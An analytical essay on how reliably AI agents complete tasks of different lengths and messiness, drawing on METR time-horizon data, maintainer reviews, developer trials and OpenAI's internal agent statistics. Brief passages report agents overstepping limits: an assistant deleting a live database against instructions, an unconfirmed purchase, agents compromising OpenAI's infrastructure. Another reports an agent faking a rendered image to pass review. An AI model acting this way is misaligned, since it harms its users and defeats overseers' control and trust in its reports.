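The GPT-5 row uses METR figures posted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). For Mythos Preview, Every's *The Fallacy of the 16-hour Agent* (2026) gives a little over three hours, read from METR's chart, and Blockchain News gives the exact figure. The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 is worked back from an adjusted estimate that METR published in March.

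Every model's 80% horizon is shorter than the formula predicts. The gap is small for Sonnet. For Mythos Preview it could be within the measurement error, since a true 50% horizon of 8.5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, would imply an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours. The gap is clearest for Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon is less than a third of the predicted value.

Some of that gap comes from how METR fits its curve. The fit assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very short task, but models sometimes do, and those failures make the fitted curve shallower everywhere. METR tested this by counting every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Errors in the recorded human times have a similar effect. After roughly correcting for them, METR estimated a 50% horizon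 of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes for Opus 4.6. That 80% horizon is still about half of what the formula predicts.

### Why success falls off early

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. The researcher Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a second number, k, to the half-life formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the curve falls steeply for short tasks and then levels out, as it would if an agent became less likely to fail the further it got. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that agents do worse on short tasks than the half-life model implies, and better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon. At a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon is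 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which gives 1 hour 49 minutes for Opus 4.6 and at least 2 hours 25 minutes for Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.6 estimate is too high and the Mythos Preview estimate may be too low, but both are closer than the half-life model's estimates.

The curve fits, but the fit may not be evidence of what happens during a task. For example, an agent might face equal numbers of difficult tasks, with a half-life of 1 hour, and easy tasks, with a half-life of 100 hours. Within each task, its chance of failing at any moment is constant. Averaged over both kinds, its 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. Nearly all the failures on short tasks come from the difficult kind, while the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind.

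Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves cannot separate these explanations, however precise the measurements. Repeated attempts at the same task can separate them under certain assumptions. If an agent fails at a constant rate, succeeding twice at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If its failure rate falls during the task, the equivalent single task is more than twice as long, and if the rate rises, it is less than twice as long. In METR's data, the equivalent task for leading models was typically about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long.

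That suggests agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's revised view. But when Zhao used only the tasks in the newer set that METR had actually timed people on, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. Another possible explanation is that difficulty for AI grows faster than human working time. Experiments that give agents the same task at several lengths would be needed to settle the question.

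Repeated attempts also show how much failures cluster in particular tasks, which a manager could then avoid delegating. A preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao discusses, estimated that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. The two lengths would be equal if agents either always solved or always failed a given task, and the first would be four times shorter if agents failed at a constant rate. Current agents fall in between, so knowing which kinds of task an agent can do removes some of the need to check its work, but far from all of it.

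### The missing 99% horizon

Nobody has measured a 99% horizon properly. METR does not report one because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the estimate. A tester would need to see about 300 independent attempts without a failure to be 95% sure that an agent's failure rate was below 1%.

Extrapolating from 50% horizons is a poor substitute for measuring 99% horizons directly. From a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives 50 seconds. Ord reports that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 at the 99% level, and he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

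An agent may have no 99% horizon. If it fails 2% of the time on even trivial tasks, no task is short enough for it to succeed 99% of the time. METR cites research in which people fail at trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts, so an unaided person has no 99.9% horizon either. Organisations achieve higher reliability by having people check each other's work, and they could have agents do the same, provided the agents did not miss the same errors.

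### Whether high reliability is catching up

For a forecast of the 2030s, the size of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters less than whether it is widening. The gap was not widening in METR's original study, in which Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

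The record since then is harder to interpret. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, the 80% horizon grew from 25 minutes to 3 hours 6 minutes, almost three doublings in eight months. The 50% horizon doubled at least as many times. The change of tasks between the two models probably exaggerates both rates. The comparison also depends heavily on Mythos Preview. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon grew less than threefold while the 50% horizon grew fivefold. When Opus 4.6 was the leading model, Fox noted in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the 80% chart was still exponential but that the speed-up since 2024 was "more ambiguous" there. So the 80% horizon has been growing quickly, though possibly a little more slowly than the 50% horizon.

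If the shape of the curve stays the same, the reliability gap is a delay whose length depends on how fast horizons grow. The table shows when agents would reach 99% success on tasks that take a person eight hours, starting from a 50% horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026.

| Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Half-life model | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 months | 2028 | 2029 |
| 7 months | 2029 | 2031 |
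| 24 months | 2036 | 2044 |

At the recent pace of progress, AI would do day-long work dependably by 2029, even under the pessimistic reliability curve. With a doubling time of two years, the same curve puts this after the 2030s, although the 50% horizon would exceed 1,000 hours by 2039. A moderate slowdown and an unfavourable reliability curve could therefore together produce something close to a plateau in autonomy, though neither would alone. These dates are probably too early for most real work because they apply to tidy, automatically scored tasks and assume that error rates can keep falling without reaching a floor.

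### Consistency, and knowing when to ask for help

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University studied reliability more directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They borrowed ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to define twelve measures of how consistently an agent behaves, how well it copes with changed conditions, how well it predicts its own failures and how much harm those failures do. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research and file-handling tasks. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier audit had found free of mistakes. Each agent attempted each task five times.

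Over those two years the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability score rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had similar scores, and Rabanser and colleagues describe an "industry-wide plateau" in reliability. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a problem in more ways.

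The score measures something different from the error rate in the 100-step example, so that result is at most indirect evidence for a plateau. For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. It equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from one success in five to four in five keeps the same consistency, 0.36, although it now makes a quarter as many errors. An agent that starts to solve some problems it used to fail every time becomes less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure independent of accuracy, and because this one is, a flat score is compatible with agents that need far less correction. The overall score also depends on whether an agent takes the same steps and uses the same amount of resources each time, which matters more to an auditor than to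 someone who only wants the right answer.

The separate measures are more informative to a supervisor. Agents coped well when the researchers made their tools fail at random, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Their stated confidence became more accurate on average, but on GAIA they got no better at distinguishing their correct answers from their wrong ones, and some of the newest models got worse. This weakness matters a lot for autonomy. If an agent is likely to get one job in ten wrong but can't reliably flag which one, a person has to check all ten instead of just that one.

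How much unreliability matters depends on how an agent is used. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may still be a good assistant, because someone reviews its work before it takes effect. Coding assistants became widely used under this kind of review. The same agent would be unacceptable answering customers unsupervised. The study has clear limits, since its two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work and the researchers used only one software set-up for each. A set-up with more checking might have raised the scores.

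### The precedent of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best historical case of a machine that worked most of the time long before it could run unsupervised. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a 2,800-mile drive across the United States, while its passengers handled the accelerator and brakes. In 2005 five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Google began its own project in 2009. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, opened a service with nobody behind the wheel to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, 25 years after the cross-country drive.

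Growth was rapid once the cars were reliable enough. By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same areas and found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. That distance is too short to compare deaths alone. American drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does better. Waymo's cars can also still request advice from remote staff in confusing situations.

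Progress also depended on the worst failures, not only on average performance. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had already hit. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

The history of self-driving cars supports a long delay between an impressive demonstration and unsupervised use. If the agents of 2025 correspond to the desert race of 2005, the same 15-year gap would put widespread unsupervised agents in 2040, and the 2030s would closely match a slow plateau. But this history is poor evidence that ability itself stalls. For most of the 2010s, a passenger would still have seen a person behind the wheel, while engineers steadily reduced how often that person had to intervene.

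Mistakes are also easier to undo in most software work than in driving. A self-driving car has to act within a second and cannot undo a collision. A coding agent can work on a copy, run tests and retry after a failure, and its developers can run thousands of attempts at once to learn from the failures. Companies can also deploy agents first where mistakes do little harm, and a new version can reach every customer on the same day instead of city by city. These differences suggest a gap shorter than 15 years for work that people can test and undo.

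They are less reassuring about work that takes effect immediately. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An agent that sends payments, contacts customers or changes live systems is more like the car, and a few serious accidents could keep people supervising such work long after the average error rate is very low.

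## From benchmarks to open environments

Agents do worse on messy work than on the tidy, automatically scored tasks behind METR's time horizons. This gap alone would only delay unsupervised agents. For a plateau, progress on messy work would also have to be much slower than on the tidy tasks. Benchmark scores could then keep rising through the 2030s while people still had to steer agents through most real jobs.

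### What a benchmark removes

METR gave three AI models from 2024 a few unfinished tasks from work on its own software. The simplest was to write short comments in ten files of code. A staff member who maintained the code did it in under five minutes, while a skilled outside contractor took 93 minutes. None of the models' roughly 30 attempts fully succeeded. According to Kwa and colleagues, the models knew the tools and techniques, which some contractors did not, but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase.

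Context here means what an experienced employee knows and the instructions leave out, such as which bugs tend to recur, or whether the employer wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. Benchmark designers remove most of the need for it, because a stranger has to be able to do the task from the instructions alone. They also use a program to score answers, so the answers need a fixed format and the tasks rarely call for judgement. METR's tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and few involve limited resources or penalties for a single mistake. The environment usually stays the same until the agent acts. In an ordinary office, a client may change the brief halfway through, a colleague may edit the same file, and a sent email can't be taken back.

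### METR's sixteen messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues turned these differences into sixteen yes-or-no questions about a task. Each "yes" adds one point to the task's messiness score.

| Aspect of the task | What adds a point |
|---|---|
| Origin | It comes from a real problem that nobody has simplified; an unusual constraint makes it much harder than routine work |
| Scarcity and mistakes | A resource can run out for good, such as a limited number of guesses; the agent cannot easily return to the starting state; a weak professional might well make a permanent mistake early on |
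| Surroundings | Conditions change even if the agent does nothing; the agent cannot easily tell which effects it caused; it has to coordinate several processes or parties in real time; an opponent exploits its weaknesses |
| Success | A program alone cannot score the result; the result must serve an unstated purpose; the agent does not know exactly how its work will score; it has no ready-made way to check its answer |
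| Demands on the agent | It has to find out things it could not have known beforehand; it has to build a tool or change its own code; it has to make itself better at a wide range of tasks |

Two contractors and a researcher rated the messiness of every METR task that takes a person a minute or more. The average score was 3.2 and the highest was 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so even the messier half of METR's tasks is less messy than much professional work.

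For tasks of a given length, each extra point of messiness lowered agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points. This figure cannot hold far outside the range METR tested. Going from the average messiness score to 12 would lower the success rate by 71 points, but most of the models succeeded less than 71% of the time.

Kwa and colleagues found similar progress on messy and tidy tasks, and no sign of a plateau specific to the messier ones. Among tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and tidier halves.

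METR acknowledges a bias in its ratings. Its researchers chose factors that seemed to make tasks hard for the models of the time, so the scores may exaggerate the effect of messiness and may apply less well to later models. One small experiment shows how hard it is to predict what will make a task harder for a model. METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names and made the instructions vaguer. The time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the document was called "ARA report", and guessed.

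### Constant and widening gaps

Suppose that the time horizon for messy work is a tenth of the horizon for tidy work, and that both double every 4.3 months. Messy work then always trails by 14 months, so the gap delays progress but doesn't slow it. Starting from 1.6 hours in spring 2026, the horizon for messy work would reach 2,000 hours around the start of 2030, compared with autumn 2028 for tidy work.

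If the horizon for messy work doubled only every two years, it would not reach 2,000 hours until about 2047. The gap between messy and tidy tasks would widen every year, and agents would still need help with long real projects throughout the 2030s, however well they did on benchmarks. METR's finding that agents improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks therefore matters more to the case for a plateau than its finding that they do worse on messy ones.

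Gaps in percentage points can be misleading because scores cannot go above 100%. Suppose that success on a tidy test is 18%, 50%, 82% and 95% in four successive years, and that a messy test follows exactly one year behind, at 5%, 18%, 50% and 82%. The gap is then 13, 32, 32 and 13 points. It widens between the first two years, although the delay is always one year. It is safer to measure how much later agents reach the same score on the messy test, and whether that lag is growing.

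### The case against METR's graph

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's measurements are too flawed to support any conclusion about real work. Several of the objections concern how long the time horizons are. No model in METR's original study had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of the tasks. The human completion times are also probably too long, since METR paid its contractors by the hour, found them mainly through its staff's contacts and had only about three successful completions per task. On METR's own code, its staff were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors.

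METR did not comment before the article appeared, but it concedes much of this in its published explanations. It accepts that the times it recorded for newcomers are probably longer than an expert would need, and that its tasks are much cleaner than paid work. It also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's daily work. It again argues that errors affecting every model alike hardly change the slope.

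Witkin replies that the errors are not uniform. If specialists would finish the long tasks much faster than METR's contractors did, but the short tasks no faster, then the true range of task lengths is narrower and the horizon has grown more slowly. This is right in principle, but the effect would be modest. Suppose that METR's eight-hour tasks take a specialist one hour, that its one-minute tasks still take a minute, and that the error grows steadily in between. Going from one minute to eight hours takes 8.9 doublings, but going to one hour takes only 5.9, so a measured doubling time of 131 days would become 197 days, which is still fast growth.

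The limited evidence available suggests the opposite error. The contractors were 14 to 19 times slower than METR's staff on tasks that took the staff five minutes, but only about 5.5 times slower on a 20-minute task. On short tasks, they also spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If METR overstated the times for short tasks most, correcting them would make growth look faster. That comparison is weak evidence because it covers only four tasks. But Kwa and colleagues also recalculated their results using only the fastest human time for each task, and then only the slowest, and found them largely unchanged. Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of ability also show the same growth.

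Witkin's point about leaked answers is harder to dismiss. Of the 35 families of longer tasks that Witkin could identify, 11 had public solutions, and the tasks in another 10 were public. Newer models may have memorised more of this material, which would make the measured trend too steep. METR keeps most of its tasks private to limit the problem, but the best check is to test models on other work and have people judge the results.

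### Code that a maintainer would accept

Programmers propose changes to an open-source project as pull requests (PRs), and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses 500 real issues from such projects but judges solutions by automatic tests instead of maintainer review. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest from September 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

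The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR scaled its results to allow for this strictness, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, with a standard error of 2.7.

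Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem. METR does not consider this a fundamental limit, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work. Automatic tests can also reject acceptable work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests can be too strict because they check for one particular solution. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found acceptable work for only one.

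Scores under maintainer review also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This suggests a widening gap, but the standard error is 5.5 points, and METR calls the evidence weak. Among models that held the record when they were released, the difference is only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap grew in the Sphinx project and, if anything, narrowed in scikit-learn.

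The gap is fairly small when converted into time. The five models averaged about 32% under maintainer review, which is what the oldest of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored on the automatic tests. That model came out about ten months before the average release date of the five, so acceptable code trailed test-passing code by very roughly ten months. These were small jobs, though, and the human versions changed only about 17 lines on average.

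Newer models have since been tested against the maintainer's standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that assesses whether a maintainer would merge a model's change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a change must pass hidden tests and is also graded against a checklist that maintainers wrote, which covers correct behaviour, damage to other features, style and the project's conventions.

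The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives June 2026 results for this benchmark and for SWE-Bench Pro, which is similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | FrontierCode | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% | 55.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% | 51.0 points |

The newer model narrowed the gap. Its odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) were 2.7 times those of Opus 4.8 on FrontierCode and 1.8 times on SWE-Bench Pro. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if the gap were widening, the odds would have risen more on SWE-Bench Pro.

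Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in November. Because the benchmark version changed, the rise from 29.3% is not an exact measure of progress. FrontierCode also omits part of a maintainer's job. Once someone has written the unstated requirements into a checklist, a grader can apply them automatically, and developers can train models to meet them.

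### Trials with working developers

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The result surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without human help. The trial is strong evidence that benchmark scores overstated how useful AI was to these developers, but it covers only the tools of early 2025.

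The follow-up, which METR (2026) published in February, began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time with AI (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

Neither result rules out zero effect, and selection probably made the benefit look smaller than it was. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of the participants kept some tasks out of the trial because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks for which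 METR had forbidden AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

METR believes that the true speed-up is larger than its estimates but considers the data very weak evidence of its size. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, compared with METR's overall figure of about 6%.

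Both trials measured how much AI helps a person who stays in charge of the work, not how much it can do alone. A tool that saves its user a fifth of their time would be consistent with a slow plateau. But in about a year, the returning developers went from being slower with AI to probably being faster, on their own projects, which have the context and unstated standards that benchmarks remove. This improvement would be hard to explain if progress had been confined to well-defined tasks.

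### Freelance projects and office work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a broader test made up of projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web applications. The 240 projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, and half of them cost $200 or less, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

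The best agent met that standard on 6 of the projects (2.5%) in October 2025. By summer 2026, the best agent met it on 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The increase is far larger than chance would explain. Claude Fable 5 achieved the 2026 result, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

Some of the increase may come from better test conditions. Agents in the first round could spend up to $30 per project, while later ones could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose developer charges more per unit of text. The testers also added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. But a client could do the same, and people increasingly use these models this way, so the higher figure is a fair measure of what agents can deliver.

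The testers also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge calibrated on older models. On those models, its average score matched the human average of about 3%. On newer models, it accepted far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. To notice this, a judge would have had to open the 3D model in design software, which AI judges do poorly.

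This is the clearest evidence of a widening gap in any of these studies, but the gap is between automatic and human scores for the same work. Anyone relying on the AI judge would have overestimated how fast agents were improving. But scores from human evaluators rose sixfold in less than a year, so the work was still improving.

Success on the index did not fall as projects got longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but failed at things a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or play-testing a game. The Center for AI Safety therefore does not calculate a time horizon for this work. A forecast that agents will handle month-long software projects by a certain date is little help in predicting whether they will be able to do a two-hour music job by then.

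OpenAI's GDPval covers office work, such as reports and spreadsheets, from a range of occupations. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA, which ranks models by comparing their work in pairs. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reported that Claude Fable 5 led the ranking in June 2026. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review* reproduces Anthropic's figures of 1,932 for Fable 5, 1,890 for Opus 4.8 and 1,769 for GPT-5.5. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 42-point lead means the judge would prefer Fable 5's work to Opus 4.8's about 56% of the time. The ratings only compare models with each other, so they do not show how much of the work an employer could use without corrections.

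Models score higher on professional tasks with checkable results. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* sets 122 tasks from 55 sub-industries, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of them. That model is newer than any with a published score on the Remote Labor Index, so it is unclear from these scores how much of the difference is due to human judgement.

### Work outside the tests

In the kinds of work tested so far, the gap between agents' benchmark scores and people's assessments of their work is more likely to be roughly constant than widening. Agents are months to a few years behind their benchmark scores when a person sets the standard, but they are improving quickly by that standard too. The main evidence against a constant gap is the slower growth in maintainers' approval, a result that depends heavily on which models and projects METR counts.

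These tests are all limited to work where somebody hands over a complete brief and judges a finished product. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, and projects whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. No task in METR's original set has more than half of the sixteen messiness factors. Managing a team or running a product for a year would have most of them, and nobody has measured how fast agents are improving at such work. Progress there could be much slower, because an agent gets few chances to practise and may wait months to learn whether a decision was right. Companies' usage data, including the figures in Naam's comparison, cover some of this work, but they also reflect how much people choose to delegate.

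## How much supervision agents need inside AI companies

OpenAI's researchers give agents real jobs every day, with the vague requests and missing context that benchmark designers remove. The company has published two reports on how those jobs turn out, both titled *Research acceleration*. The first came out on 6 September 2026 and the second on 18 November. Google released a chart on the same subject in October. This evidence covers only two companies and mostly concerns software, but it is the most direct public record of how often agents finish real work without help.

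### How OpenAI counted successes

For the September account, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked. It grouped the jobs by the estimated time a person would have needed. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

OpenAI left out jobs whose outcome was uncertain. This probably makes the agents look better, because jobs with a clear outcome, such as fixing a bug, tend to be better defined than requests to explore an idea. An AI classifier can also overrate agents' work, as the AI judge on the Remote Labor Index did. But OpenAI's classifier had more evidence to use, since the company counted only jobs for which it could find out what had happened.

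The September successes include jobs in which a person stepped in, while OpenAI describes the November figures as work that agents complete on their own. Naam notes that the company also updated its method in between. The two sets of figures therefore can't be joined into one series, and the comparison of March with October below uses only the second report.

### Success by length and kind of work

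| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The odds of success rose 2.9-fold for the shorter jobs and 3.6-fold for the longer ones. But agents left alone in October still failed at more than half of the jobs in both groups.

The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's success rates for communication, analysis and research infrastructure tasks from August to October. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds technical questions and training environments.

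| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Some of this spread may reflect task length, since answering a question usually takes less time than writing software. Supervisors can still use the pattern to decide where to focus, leaving agents to monitor training runs while closely checking the software they write. But one monitoring job in five still goes wrong, and someone has to catch those failures.

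In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents completed about a third of four-to-eight-hour jobs without human help. This result is compatible with the announcement, because a system that works under direction and sometimes completes a job of several days still needs a supervisor.

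### Where people still step in

In the six months before the September account, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour jobs that agents completed. A one-line clarification counts the same as an hour of debugging, so the figure doesn't measure how much of a researcher's day the interventions took.

Usage data limit how much supervision agents could have received. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), by October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, or about 46 hours of agent time, 11 times as much as in May. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day supervising would have had ten minutes for each hour of agent work, compared with almost two hours in May. Two thirds of researchers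 ran four or more agents at once at their busiest. Researchers were clearly no longer watching agents step by step. They may still have spent as much time supervising each finished job as before, because some of the agent hours went into work they later threw away.

People still decided what to work on. In the September account, OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category had grown since January, notably technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Measuring by amount of text understates planning, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and the code for it may take thousands of lines.

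Interviews with staff support the same conclusion, with one exception. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea and models with helping to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that his or her own main idea only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring attributed every idea they named to people for both models. Two researchers' recollections are slight evidence of a trend, but they concern pretraining, where researchers had credited models with no core ideas for GPT-6 Astra.

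Researchers' complaints to OpenAI were mostly about quality and judgement. They said agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth testing, and produce "AI slop" that someone has to review closely before using it on a larger scale. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. Yet in one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having the help of a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

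Agents have also replaced some of the help that researchers used to get from each other. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that replaced it. Measuring these declines didn't require a classifier, so they are good evidence that agents got better at troubleshooting.

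Another kind of supervision, meant to stop agents from doing harm, increased during the year. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service in which it ran training environments and restored it with heavy restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and expanded its monitoring. In August it restricted Astra further because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Agents needed more of this supervision as they became more capable, and even one that never made a coding mistake would be subject to it.

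Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a similar but less detailed account. It found that some components of AI research were becoming automated while humans remained involved, but found no significant acceleration of the research process from end to end. The following month, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recent gains partly to AI that helps develop AI but said that human oversight would remain essential, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*.

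### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, had already expressed scepticism about self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). In November he used the companies' figures to make the strongest available argument that forecasters who rely on benchmarks misjudge autonomy.

Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on jobs about 9 minutes long inside Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes long inside OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tasks and the Epoch Capabilities Index are 41 times longer for Google (roughly 6 hours) and 33 times longer for OpenAI (roughly 9 hours). The original "AI 2027" scenario, a 2025 forecast of very fast progress, is off by a factor of more than 100. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew slowly between June and October.

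Google published data for only one period, so the claim that the gap is widening depends entirely on OpenAI's data. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so at METR's recent pace of 4.3 months per doubling, real work would trail the benchmark-based estimates by less than two years. As with messy tasks in general, the gap would have to keep growing to produce a plateau.

### How much of the gap is real

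Some of the gap comes from the benchmark estimates of 6 and 9 hours, which were converted from capability scores. Compared with the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured for the early Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's 16 minutes is 12 times shorter instead of 33. That comparison understates the gap, since OpenAI's newest models in October were probably stronger than a model from April, but it shows how much the size of the gap depends on the conversion.

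The two sides also measure task time differently. METR times newcomers, while the natural comparison inside a company is a colleague who knows the code. Naam allows that this difference could account for a factor of ten. Dividing by ten leaves gaps of 3.3 and 4.1 times, or about two doublings. Dividing instead by 5.5, the factor METR found on its 20-minute job, leaves gaps of 6 and 7.5 times. Across both corrections, the remaining delay at the recent pace would be between seven months and a year. Both assume that OpenAI's estimates describe an insider's time. If the estimates describe a competent newcomer's time, Naam's full gap remains.

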